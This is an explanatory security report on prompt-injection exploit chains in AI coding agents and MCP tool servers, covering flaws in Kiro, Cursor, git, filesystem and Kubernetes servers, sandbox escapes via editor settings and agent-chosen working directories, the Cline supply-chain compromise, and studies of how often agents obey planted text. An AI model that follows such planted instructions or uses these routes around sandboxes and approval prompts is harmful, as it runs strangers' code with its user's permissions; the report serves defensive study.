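Asking again after every change would not work well either, because developers change their projects all day and most would soon click "yes" without reading. The editor has to distinguish the user's changes from the agent's, and Kiro's file tool did not do that.

SecurityWeek describes a related flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54136, that let an attacker replace the command of a tool server the user had already approved, without triggering a new warning. The attacker needed a way to change the project's files, for example by contributing to a shared repository.

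### What version 0.11 changed

AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a security bulletin from 2 June, lists Kiro 0.11 as the first fixed version and offers no workaround for older ones. From that version on, the agent needs the user's explicit approval to write to files that can make the editor run code. The task feature and the trust prompt are unchanged.

Kiro's August 2026 documentation page *Privacy and security* lists the protected files. They include everything in the folder where VS Code keeps a project's settings and tasks, everything in the `.git` folder, and any file called `mcp.json`. The list may have grown since version 0.11. If the user declines a change, the agent skips that file and continues with the rest of its task.

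Kiro has a "supervised" mode for people who want to check the agent's work, but the agent saves its changes before the user reviews them. The review comes at the end of the agent's turn, and Kiro restores the old files if the user rejects the changes. That could be too late for a file that the editor acts on as soon as it appears, as the Slack test with Cursor showed. Kiro now asks for approval before writing to protected files, both in supervised mode and in the default mode, where the agent works on its own.

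The protection depends on a list of names, so it covers only the files that the developers thought of. It also covers only the file tool, while terminal commands, which can write files as well, have separate rules. Kiro asks before running a command unless the user has marked it as trusted, and it recognises trusted commands by how they begin. It does not examine special characters or chained commands, the same omission that caused the check in aws-mcp-server to fail. AWS warns of this in Kiro's documentation and advises users to keep the list of trusted commands short.

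An approval request for a task file is easier to judge than many others. If Mia asked about resizing pictures and the agent wants to change what happens when she opens her project, the change has nothing to do with her request. Other approval requests can mislead users about what they are approving. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a symbolic link flaw that did this in six coding assistants.

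AWS fixed its product, but some of the other vendors that Kalendarov and colleagues contacted about related flaws declined to act or had not released a patch.

### IDEsaster: more than 30 flaws in six months

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a study of coding assistants. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor combined with other programming tools.) Over six months, Marzouk found more than 30 flaws, including at least one in every product studied, and 24 of them received CVE numbers.

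The Hacker News describes three of the attacks. Each one combines an agent that follows planted text, a file tool that writes without asking, and an old feature of the editor:

| What the agent writes | What the editor then does | Harm | Products with a CVE for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a data file with a link to its schema | downloads the schema from that address | private data leaves the computer | Cursor, Roo Code, Junie |
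| the editor's settings for a project | starts a program named in the settings | code runs | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed |
| a workspace file, which can group several folders | applies the settings in that file | code runs | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code |

The data leak is the least obvious of these. Editors download a schema, which describes what a data file should contain, so they can underline mistakes. An agent that has read a password could include it in a schema address on the attacker's website, which would receive the password when the editor requested the schema. Many attacks on the filesystem server lacked such a way to send data out.

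The editor sent the request even while it showed the user a preview of the change, according to Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*. The editor handles a previewed file much like any other open file, so it fetches the schema before the user accepts or rejects the change.

The settings attack works because editors run other programs to check code. For PHP, for instance, a setting gives the path to the checking program. If that setting points to a program the attacker has chosen, the editor runs it when somebody opens or creates a PHP file. The method Tom's Hardware describes changes a program file already in the project, which avoids the problem that stopped Cyata's git hooks from running, their lack of execute permission.

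In CurXecute, the attacker changed the agent's configuration by adding a tool server, while in IDEsaster, the attacker used features of the underlying editor that are older than the agent and unrelated to AI.

### Did the agent make old features dangerous?

Marzouk argues that the makers of coding assistants left the underlying editor out of their threat model, the list of dangers they plan for. They treated its features as safe "because they've been there for years", Marzouk told The Hacker News. Letting a setting specify which program to run was reasonable when only the computer's owner could change it. Once an agent can change it too, anyone whose text the agent reads may be able to influence that choice.

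These features were already risky before coding agents. An attacker could always put a dangerous settings file in a project and wait for a victim to download it, which is why VS Code asks users whether they trust a project. With an agent, a stranger can now affect the settings after the user has answered, even in a project that the user wrote alone and has every reason to trust.

Marzouk's argument explains the Kiro flaw well. The Hacker News' selection lists Kiro only under the data leak, with no CVE number. Two months later, in February 2026, Cymulate reported that Kiro's agent could also write tasks. By then, the makers of other assistants had faced the same kind of problem with settings files. VS Code already restricted such changes by its own agent, but Kiro still lacked that restriction on the feature it had inherited.

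Every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable, meaning that at least one attack worked on each. For some products, that attack may have leaked data without executing code. Tom's Hardware names ten products, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI as well as the editors. Neither news account explains how Marzouk chose them, which models the tests used, or how often the attacks succeeded. The ten include most of the well-known assistants, so a biased choice is unlikely to explain the result.

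The count of 30 flaws also overstates their variety, because many are the same mistake in different products. The three attacks in the table account for ten of the 24 CVE numbers, since each product gets its own number. The repetition supports Marzouk's argument, because it is hard to see why so many separate teams would make the same mistake unless they had all overlooked the same thing.

The two attacks that run code also work only if the agent can write files without approval. The Hacker News notes that this was the default for project files, so most users would have been exposed. A user who approved every change by hand would have had a chance to stop those attacks, but not the data leak.

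The study concludes that nobody can eliminate this type of flaw in the short term, because that would require redesigning how editors let agents read and write. Protecting individual files, as Cursor and Kiro do, is much easier and stops the known attacks, but editors have many settings, and every extension can add more. Cursor's later flaws suggest Marzouk was right that a list of protected files is hard to keep complete. Before version 2.5, for example, the agent could write git settings that made git run commands, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26268*.

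### Another assistant's settings

In June 2026, a flaw in Cursor showed that a list of protected files can have less predictable gaps, such as another product's settings file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users define hooks, which are commands that run at certain moments in the agent's work. Cursor read Claude Code's settings file and ran the hooks it found there without asking for separate approval. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) explains that a malicious project or a file created by the agent could supply such a hook, which would run when the agent finished its turn.

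Reading another product's settings is convenient for people who use both products. Each format an editor supports for compatibility also adds files that can start programs, and the user may not know that the editor reads them. A developer listing the dangerous files in Cursor would naturally begin with Cursor's own and those of VS Code, and might overlook files from other products. Mia could have been exposed to this flaw without ever installing Claude Code.

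Version 3.0.0 fixed the flaw. The vulnerability record lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.5 but no test with planted text, so the evidence is in the lowest grade.

The flaw would also have let an attacker escape Cursor's sandbox. A sandbox around the agent's commands has to allow writing in the project, because that is where the agent works. If the editor, which runs outside the sandbox, later reads one of those files and starts a program, the program runs outside the sandbox too. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) covers research into this problem by the security company Pillar. Sandboxing the whole editor would also contain such a program, but many developers would find that awkward to work with.

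### A sandbox whose limits the agent could choose

Another flaw from June 2026 involved Cursor's sandbox rather than a settings file. Cursor runs the agent's terminal commands in this sandbox by default, and each command can write in its working directory, the folder where it starts. This is normally the project folder, but the model could choose another because the working directory was an argument of the tool call. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) explains that if the model named a sensitive folder elsewhere on the computer, the sandbox would allow writing there.

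Cursor's sandbox was meant to restrict the agent, but Cursor let the agent set one of the sandbox's limits. Even if the operating system enforced those limits perfectly, an attacker could have used this flaw to overwrite the program that sets up the sandbox. Later commands would then have run without a sandbox.

INCIBE rates this flaw as critical and lists 3.0 as the fixed version. A safe host application has to set the sandbox's limits from the folder the user opened and refuse any working directory outside it. The working-directory argument is useful and harmless as long as it only selects a folder within those limits.

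Flaws like these are hard to find by searching for a single type, because their CWE labels differ. The labels include command injection for CurXecute, improper authorisation for Cursor's settings file, wrong permissions for Kiro's tasks and code injection for the hooks. In all four cases, an agent could write a file that the editor treated as an instruction.

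## How well is it shown that planted text reaches the flawed argument?

Proving that a server is faulty does not show how often an attacker could exploit the fault through planted text. A server that mishandles the file name "salt & pepper" does so every time it receives that name, until its developers change the code. But a model that reads planted instructions may supply such a name once in three attempts or once in a thousand, depending on the model, the host application, the wording of the instructions and what the user asked for.

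Researchers completed the whole chain against aws-mcp-server, the Kubernetes server and Cursor, but not against Anthropic's filesystem and git servers. They did not report success rates.

### Getting a harmful value past the model

Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and confirmed 106 flaws. Those flaws had led to 67 CVE numbers by publication in May 2026.

For each suspicious argument, the VIPER-MCP system wrote four differently worded requests and gave each one to the agent. It compared each value that reached the server with the intended one, then reworded the most promising request for the next round.

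Two worked cases show why the rounds were necessary. In a path traversal case, the model replaced the harmful value with an ordinary one of the kind the tool expected, and full success took five rounds (20 requests). In a command injection case, the harmful value had to contain a quotation mark, but the model kept escaping the mark, which made the value harmless. Success took eight rounds (32 requests). In both cases, the model seems to have been correcting text that looked malformed.

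An attacker who plants text in an issue can't see what the victim's server received, so they can't make this kind of step-by-step correction during the attack. But most of these servers are free to download, so the attacker can connect one to the same model and practice the attack beforehand.

Sun and colleagues compared five models on 130 servers with known flaws, but they don't report how often the agent refused or altered a value across all their tests. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write the attack requests, it mostly refused, and the system triggered a flaw in two servers at most. When Haiku was the agent and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests, the system succeeded on 83 servers, compared with 84 to 88 when the other models were the agent. So a model that refuses to write an attack may still carry one out, probably because a request with an odd file name looks like ordinary work.

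The study's threat model also covers text that a user asks the agent to process, but the tests used only direct requests. They don't show whether a model would accept the same value from a web page it was summarising.

### Sending the value without a model

In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) tested tools without an agent. Their system uses a model to choose checks based on each tool's description, then sends hostile values straight to the tool, normally for 60 seconds. If a tool is described as staying within one folder, ToFu tries paths that lead out of it and, where it can, records which files the tool opens. The researchers treat the delivery of an attack as a separate question.

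ToFu reported 508 possible bugs across 273 servers with 3,405 tools. Manual checks ruled out 103 and merged 152 duplicates, leaving 253 verified bugs that affected 343 tools in 118 servers.

Most of these bugs are milder than the flaws in the git or Kubernetes servers:

| Kind of bug | Number | What a hostile value can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | come back unchanged in the tool's reply, which is dangerous mainly if a web page displays it |
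| Path traversal | 64 | reach files outside the intended folder |
| Log injection | 58 | forge entries in a log |
| Command injection | 3 | run a command |
| Other | 13 | mostly make the server contact an address it shouldn't, or leak data |

Some tests damaged the researchers' own machine. One server deleted files outside its folder, and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened.

Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP on the same 273 servers. Its code analysis flagged 48 of them, but its agent confirmed an exploit in only 11. Some of the alerts on the other 37 were probably false, so the gap doesn't show how often the model blocked an exploit. In at least one case, though, the agent was the reason an exploit wasn't confirmed. ToFu had found that a tool would contact any address it received, but VIPER-MCP's agent supplied only a harmless public one. The 11 confirmed exploits also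 need careful interpretation, because four were in tools meant to run whatever code they receive.

### Why neither count is a rate of compromise

Sun and colleagues found about one flaw for every 376 repositories, while Ananto and colleagues found bugs in 43% of their servers. The figures differ so much because Sun and colleagues searched a huge collection for three kinds of flaw and counted only new ones with a visible effect. Ananto and colleagues counted many more kinds, including minor ones, in a much smaller group. They kept only servers that had at least ten stars on GitHub (a rough sign of popularity), were written in one of two programming languages, and could complete a call without a login.

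ToFu could exercise only some of the 3,405 tools, and in three repeat runs it executed about 1,500. The 343 affected tools are about a tenth of the full set, but that fraction is therefore not a useful estimate of the share of all tools that are affected.

Neither study counted users or attacks, so neither measured the rate of compromise, which is the share of users whom attackers harmed over some period. One faulty server with a million users exposes more people than a hundred abandoned ones, but even its users are safe from planted text if their agents never read anything hostile.

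Agents have many opportunities to read planted text. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, examined 177 tools in 20 widely used servers and confirmed that 95 could bring an attacker's text into the model's input. They counted tools with this path rather than successful attacks because success varies so much with the model and the wording.

### How often do coding agents follow planted text?

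Several studies directly measured whether planted text reaches the flawed argument. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Fifteen of its 41 scenarios involved coding. *IterInject* (2026) compared a plain planted instruction with one that a program repeatedly reworded based on the agent's responses. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested agents on repositories with poisoned files and varied the user's request. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) used a standard set of injections. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, collected 43 attacks that people had posted on GitHub and replayed them against five models.

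| Test | Agent or model | Success | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 271,588 attempts in total |
| *IterInject*, plain instruction | Claude Code | 1 of 9 | 9 targets |
| *IterInject*, reworded instruction | Claude Code | 5 of 9 | 9 targets |
| *Beyond the Payload*, preparing a project | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | about 40 runs |
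| same | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | about 40 runs |
| same | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | about 40 runs |
| same | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | about 40 runs |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 30 cases |
| same | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 30 cases |
| Nakibly and Babo | GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | one response per attack |
| same | GPT-5.6 Terra; Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 each | one response per attack |

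Small differences in the table mean little. In *AutoRedClaw*, Codex and Claude Code differ by only two cases out of 30, which could easily be chance. Claude Code also completed only 36.7% of its legitimate tasks in that test, compared with 70% for Codex.

The host application seems to matter as well as the model. GPT-5.4 followed the poisoned files more often in Codex than in OpenCode, another coding agent, and the same gap appeared in other tasks. The user's request made an even larger difference. For Codex with GPT-5.4, *Beyond the Payload* recorded success rates ranging from 5% for one combination of task and wording to 51% for another.

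The competition's low percentages include every failed experiment by every participant. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which tool call to target, which a stranger posting an issue usually wouldn't. They also had to keep the attack out of the agent's final answer, which made success harder. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, not as an estimate of real-world frequency. Real attacks may exceed that bound, because an attacker would reuse the text that worked best, which could succeed far more often than the average attempt.

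Four of the five models that Nakibly and Babo tested never followed the planted text, which fits the wider trend of models becoming harder to attack. Some of this resistance blocked the user's task too, since Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 cases. The attackers had also written these texts for other agents, and nobody reworded them after a failure. In *IterInject*, rewording raised the number of full successes from one to five, but none of the three attempts to make lasting changes to files fully succeeded. The attacks on Cursor and Kiro depended on that step.

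Some reported success rates are higher. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher used a web page to make Claude Code run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic responded that the product works as designed. The AI Now Institute showed in 2026 that text planted in third-party code could lead Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program. Outside coding, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which includes email and legal document tasks, measured attack success rates of 58.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

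None of these tests measured how often planted text makes a model supply a harmful value to a flawed argument, so applying a figure like 23% to the git server would be a guess. Success in the tests usually meant an action that the agent's own tools already allowed, such as running a command. A flawed argument might be easier to reach, because a request to read a file in Mia's Notes folder looks innocent even if the file is a link to her passwords, but it might also be harder when the harmful value contains a stray quotation mark that the model may correct.

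### Attacks outside the laboratory

In June 2026 the security company Tenet tested planted text on other companies' agents. It submitted false error reports to Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software, and coding agents fetched the reports through MCP. Agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

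The rate was probably so high because a developer who asks an agent to fix reported errors wants it to act on the reports. The test is strong evidence that planted text can cause code to run in real working environments. It provides less evidence about whether planted text reaches flawed arguments, because the agents ran the code using their ordinary ability to run commands.

The best-documented criminal case began in a build service, which runs automated jobs for a software project. The project was Cline, a coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Cline's makers had set up Claude Code to sort new issues on GitHub. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that any GitHub user could start Claude Code by opening an issue, and that Claude Code had permission to run commands.

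On 9 February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that planted text could take over the agent. Eight days later an unknown attacker used the same weakness to publish an altered version of Cline, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Khan had tested the flaw only on a copy of the project, according to a statement in the AI Incident Database.

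Investigators had to reconstruct the attack, but the link to planted text is well supported. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* identifies an issue whose title the attacker copied from Khan's published example. isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* traces the stolen publishing credential to the issue-sorting job. Cline's makers had removed that job but not cancelled the credential.

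The altered package stayed available for about eight hours, and Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* puts the downloads at roughly 4,000. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) describes a single change, an installation script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. No malicious code reached users, but they did get unrequested software with wide powers.

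This case involved a build service rather than a user's local tool server. The agent already had permission to run commands, so the attacker didn't need a faulty check on a tool's arguments. The altered package did reach developers' own computers, but as an ordinary installation or update, and no agent had to read anything there.

Nakibly and Babo looked for similar attempts across 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and comments on GitHub, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026. They found 43 attacks in hidden text, about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 24 targeted an agent that the project ran, and 19 addressed any coding agent that read them, which could include one on a developer's laptop. Nineteen of the 43 tried to steal secrets such as access keys. Eleven came from a single account and tried to get agents to promote that account's projects. Security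 researchers probably wrote a few of the attacks.

This is a record of attempts and does not show how many succeeded. It is also incomplete, because the search covered only text that GitHub hides from human readers and would have missed the Cline attack, whose text was in a visible title. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed, so an agent searching old issues could still read them.

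An attempt closer to a user's own files became known in October 2026. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the security company Forever Security found an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was meant to make Codex install a malicious package. This attempt also relied on an agent's normal ability to install software.

No criminal is known to have used planted text to exploit a flawed argument in a local tool server. A large, noisy campaign is therefore unlikely, since someone would probably have noticed thousands of damaged projects, just as Cline's makers noticed the altered package within hours. Quiet attacks could have gone unnoticed, because stealing a key may leave only one normal-looking tool call, which many servers never log, and no public search covers instructions planted in a private email or a company's Slack.

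Attackers may also have had easier options, which could explain why no attacks on flawed arguments are known. If an agent can run commands, an attacker can plant text instructing it to run one, as happened in several of the GitHub attacks. Attackers could turn to these flaws as host applications restrict what agents can do directly.

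## What do the exploit chains have in common?

The table compares the main cases to show what they have in common. Attackers could plant text in places as different as a Slack message, a program's log and a comment in a Python file, and the tools they could reach through it also varied widely. "Not tested" means that nobody reported an agent following planted text of that kind.

| Case | Content read | Tool reached | Failed check | Type of weakness | Also needed | Harm | Evidence |
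|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem server, prefix flaw | any (not tested) | reading and writing files | compared folder names as plain text | path traversal (CWE-22) | neighbouring folder with a longer name | files read or changed | direct request |
| Filesystem server, link flaw | any (not tested) | reading and writing files | error handler discarded a refusal | link following (CWE-59) | a link to the target file | files read or changed; code runs at login | direct request, link made by hand |
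| Anthropic's git server, option flaw | issue or web page (not tested) | comparing versions | accepted values that begin with a dash | argument injection (CWE-88) | nothing | file overwritten | flaw in code |
| Anthropic's git server, creation flaw | issue or web page (not tested) | creating a repository | did not check the location | path containment | a second tool that writes files | code runs | flaw in code |
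| Independent git server | commit message | creating a repository | pasted branch name into a shell line | command injection (CWE-77) | nothing | code runs | direct request |
| iPhone simulator server | app's screen (not tested) | tapping the screen | pasted press duration into a shell line | command injection (CWE-78) | nothing | code runs | flaw in code |
| Claude's Chrome extension | web page (not tested) | opening an address | did not escape quotation marks | command injection | model copies an odd address exactly | code runs | flaw in code or direct request |
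| aws-mcp-server | comment in a code file | AWS commands | checked only the start of the line | command injection | user mentions the file, then asks for an AWS command | code runs | end-to-end |
| Kubernetes server, 2025 | program's log | changing the number of copies | pasted namespace into a shell line | command injection | nothing | code runs on the operator's computer | end-to-end |
| Kubernetes server, 2026 | program's log | general `kubectl` tool | allowed dangerous options | argument injection | operator logs in with a token | token stolen | end-to-end |
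| Cursor (CurXecute) | Slack message | built-in file tool | saved the edit before the user answered | untrusted functionality (CWE-829) | nothing | code runs | end-to-end |
| Kiro | web page | built-in file tool | did not ask before writing a task | wrong permissions | user reopens the folder | code runs | end-to-end |

The CWE numbers come from the official vulnerability records. GCVE reproduces the records for the filesystem server's prefix and link flaws, and Intruder reproduces the record for the git option flaw.

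The chains share four elements. Outsiders can write something the agent reads. The same agent has a tool that acts with the user's permissions. The tool, or the host application around it, trusts the values the model supplies. The harm comes from a feature working as its developers intended. One way to judge how much each element matters is to ask which chains would still work without it.

### Text from outsiders

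All five of the end-to-end chains start with an attacker writing something that Mia's agent reads. If only Mia could write what it reads, an attacker couldn't use the agent to exploit the flaws, though they would still exist and a model might trigger one by accident.

Some of the flaws don't need planted text, though. Beber's attacker typed the requests, a link in a downloaded project might have leaked a file by itself, and an attacker can call an exposed Kubernetes server directly.

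In the Slack test and the 2026 Kubernetes test, the attacker already had some access, but less than the person whose agent read the attacker's text.

### A powerful tool in the same agent

Suppose Mia used one agent to read logs and another, which never saw the logs, to manage her cluster. Text planted in a log could then produce a misleading summary but couldn't change the cluster. This protection fails if she passes the summary to the second agent, because planted instructions can survive in it. The NSA warns that one agent's output may work as an instruction to the next.

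Keeping tool servers apart would not break the chains that need only one server. The Kubernetes server has both the tool that reads logs and the tool that changes the cluster, and the independent git server reads commit messages and also had the flawed tool. Breaking those chains would mean removing one of the tools from the server or the agent.

Separation also makes agents less useful. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, measured this for attacks that spread from one server to another:

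| Rule for passing data between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| ask the user each time | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| never allow it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user for permission looks like the best compromise, but Maloyan and Namiot assumed that users read every request carefully. They acknowledge that real users may click "allow" out of habit.

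The other way to remove this element is to give the tool less power. A sandbox limited to one project would have contained most of the damage from the filesystem, git and simulator servers, but less of the damage from the AWS server, which needs the user's cloud credentials. The sandbox would have stopped the Cursor and Kiro chains only if it had covered the editor as well as the agent.

### One value, two interpretations

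A correct check in the tool server would have stopped most of the chains. In many of the failed checks, the code that checked a value interpreted it differently from the program that used it. The filesystem server compared paths character by character, while the operating system treats a path as a series of folder names. The AWS server checked only the first words of a line, but a shell runs the whole line. Anthropic's git server treated a value as the name of a version, but git interpreted it as an option.

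This is why checking types helped so little. The NSA recommends validating arguments against a schema and an expected range, and also against the "intended context" in which a program will process them. For a git server, that means checking what git will do with the value.

Some failures don't fit this pattern. In the link flaw, the server worked out where the link led and correctly refused the request, but an error handler then overrode the refusal. The git server had no check to enforce the repository limit. In Cursor and Kiro, the file tool wrote the file as intended, but the host application didn't ask for approval first.

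The general `kubectl` tool is harder to secure because its developers meant it to accept any option. The server can block options that are nearly always dangerous, but it can't determine whether the model issued a particular command because the operator wanted it or because of text in a log entry.

### Features that people rely on

The exploit chains in the table use settings that start programs at login, git's filters, an option that changes the address `kubectl` contacts, and tasks that run when a folder opens. None of them needs to corrupt a program's memory, which is how attackers have traditionally taken over programs. Beber makes this point about the filesystem attack.

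Without such features, the Cursor and Kiro chains would fail, as would the attempts to run code through the filesystem server and Anthropic's git server. An attacker could still read and overwrite files, but reading and writing are also ordinary features, and a filesystem server would be useless without them.

A tool server's developers can sometimes leave out the dangerous feature. They don't need a shell to count words or tap a screen, so users lose nothing without it. But removing git's filters or the editors' tasks would affect people who depend on them. Attacks that use these features are also harder to spot because the features have ordinary uses, and git running a filter is not suspicious in itself.

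### Who is the confused deputy?

Anthropic's git server was a clear case of a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The server had permission to write to any of Mia's files, and the option flaw let the attacker, who had no such permission, use the server's.

Beber's test is an even closer match. In it, someone with a low-privilege account got a program running for a more privileged user to open that user's files.

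An attack that uses planted text involves two confused deputies. The model, which has access to the tools, treats a stranger's instruction as part of its task. The server, which has access to the files, then receives a normal-looking call from a host application it has good reason to trust. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian apply the term to the model in some systems with tools. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, applies it to the server, because MCP doesn't inherently give the server the identity of the user who started a request.

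That missing information matters for a server that many people share, but much less on Mia's laptop, where she is the only user. There, the server would need to distinguish values that came from Mia from values that came from a log. Even the host application may be unable to do this, because the model read both her input and the log before it wrote the value.

MCP's security documentation uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for attacks on proxy servers, which forward requests to other services. Shen and colleagues describe these attacks in their catalogue of threats as a way to bypass the consent that each client is supposed to obtain. None of the cases in the table is such an attack.

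### A chain in which no check failed

In February 2026 the browser security company LayerX published an exploit chain in which no argument check failed. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who asked Claude to look at recent calendar events and take care of them. One event contained plainly worded instructions to fetch and run some code. Claude passed the instructions to an extension called Desktop Commander, which ran the code on the user's computer.

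Desktop Commander ran the commands it received, as it is designed to do. Better argument validation would not have helped, because the arguments were valid. LayerX blames a "trust boundary violation", in which text from a low-risk source like a calendar can reach a tool that runs code. LayerX demonstrated the attack end to end but doesn't name the model or give a success rate.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic describes MCP in Claude Desktop as a local development tool whose users choose which servers to run and what to allow. A spokesperson added that the attack requires the victim to have deliberately installed these tools and permitted them to run without prompts.

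LayerX presents the lack of a confirmation prompt as part of the flaw and doesn't mention that the user had to grant this permission. Its severity score of 10.0 is also too high, because that score is reserved for attacks that require no user action, and this one starts only when the user asks about the calendar.

Anthropic's position is reasonable but incomplete. Somebody who installs a tool for running commands and turns off the confirmation prompts has accepted that the model may run commands, but presumably only for their own purposes. They may not have realised that anyone who can add an event to their calendar might be able to choose a command for the model to run.

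LayerX goes too far in arguing that calendar data should never reach such a tool without explicit consent. A user might want Claude to act on a weekly calendar reminder to run a backup. However, Claude may not distinguish that reminder from a stranger's invitation.

Planted text can therefore cause serious harm without a faulty check if the agent already has a tool that runs commands. Faulty checks matter most to people who have chosen more limited tools. A user who installs an extension for opening web pages has not agreed to let it run shell commands, but a missing escape in its code allowed it to do so anyway.

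Anthropic's responses roughly follow this distinction. It rated the Chrome extension flaw as high severity and fixed it, but rejected the calendar report. It was less consistent with the git server. Cyata first reported that the server ignored the user's repository limit and could create repositories anywhere, which clearly went beyond what users had agreed to. Anthropic marked that report as merely informative and reopened it only after Cyata sent a second report with the option flaw and code execution.

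### The case for ordinary coding errors

These flaws can be seen as familiar mistakes that developers can fix one server at a time. Koi's *Promptjacking* places the Chrome extension's flaw in one of the "oldest and best-understood categories" of vulnerability. The standard fixes also predate agents, and none requires a change to MCP.

If the protocol caused these flaws, every server with a similar tool should have them. The large scans found that many servers did not.

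Evidence for this view comes from both filesystem flaws, the git option flaw, the simulator server, the Chrome extension, the independent git server, the AWS server and the 2025 Kubernetes flaw. In each case, one team could have broken the chain in its own code without waiting for Anthropic to change the protocol or for anyone to build a model that ignores planted text.

Shen and colleagues divide the work similarly, cataloguing threats by the kind of repair they need. They assign traditional web vulnerabilities in badly written servers to secure coding, and prompt injection to the host application, which has to keep outside text separate from instructions.

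This view explains why a value was dangerous, but not how a stranger was able to supply it. It also doesn't help with the LayerX case, where there was no coding error to fix.

### The case against the design

The opposing view is that the protocol, or the way agents combine tools, creates the risk. The best example is Anthropic's git and filesystem servers, where each server's ordinary behaviour helped the other run code. The LayerX chain, in which a calendar and a command tool both worked correctly, also supports this view.

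The NSA leans towards seeing the risks of MCP systems as systemic. It writes that they are not "isolated problems that can be patched" at the interface or endpoint, and calls for changes at every stage from the protocol's design to monitoring. But it also concludes that MCP's security currently depends on "implementation discipline", which leaves server developers with much of the responsibility.

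Maloyan and Namiot analyzed an early version of the specification and argue against the protocol itself. They name three weaknesses. Servers declare their own capabilities, and nobody verifies them. A server can request text from the host's model using messages that look as if the user wrote them. The protocol also sets no boundaries between servers connected to the same host. The first two weaknesses help malicious servers, but the servers in the table were not malicious. The lack of boundaries is relevant to the git and filesystem combination.

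Maloyan and Namiot also ran 847 attack scenarios against three models from 2024, both through MCP and through direct function calls. Instructions planted in retrieved content succeeded in 31.2% of cases with direct calls and 47.8% with MCP. This is the most direct evidence that the protocol makes these attacks more likely to succeed. The difference is hard to interpret because the tools, the planted text and the prompting were the same in both conditions, and Maloyan and Namiot don't explain why MCP made the models more likely to follow the instructions.

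Their proposed extension to MCP adds signed certificates, authenticated messages and a permission request before data passes between servers. They report that it cut attack success from 52.8% to 12.4% overall, and from 61.3% to 8.7% for attacks that spread between servers. But they also report 8.7% for a complete ban on passing data between servers, and 31.7% for asking the user, which is the extension's default. The security benefit may therefore be smaller than reported, or the loss of useful work larger.

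The researchers concede that most of the remaining attacks came through legitimately retrieved content, a problem that "cannot be solved at the protocol layer". All five end-to-end chains in the table began with such content.

OX Security's April 2026 advisory, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, criticises how Anthropic's MCP software kits start local tool servers. The kits run whatever command the host application gives them. If the command doesn't start a tool server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run. OX Security calls this an architectural decision rather than a traditional coding error, because every product built on the kits inherits it. Anthropic responded that the behaviour was by design and that developers were responsible for sanitising input.

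The strongest evidence for OX Security's position is the number of separate teams that let untrusted input reach that command. Its advisory lists ten affected products. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* says it is fair to hold developers responsible for what they build, and notes that GitHub's own installation withstood the tests. It also argues that so many successful attacks show developers are failing to meet that responsibility. A safer default in the kits would protect users of products whose developers never thought about the problem.

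However, only one of the ten entries, for the code editor Windsurf, begins with planted text. The Windsurf flaw is the same kind as CurXecute, and OX Security lists it as reported but not patched. In most of the other products, the attacker enters the command through a web interface or a settings file. A safer start-up function also couldn't have prevented the flaws in the filesystem, git or Kubernetes servers, because an attacker could use them only once the server was running.

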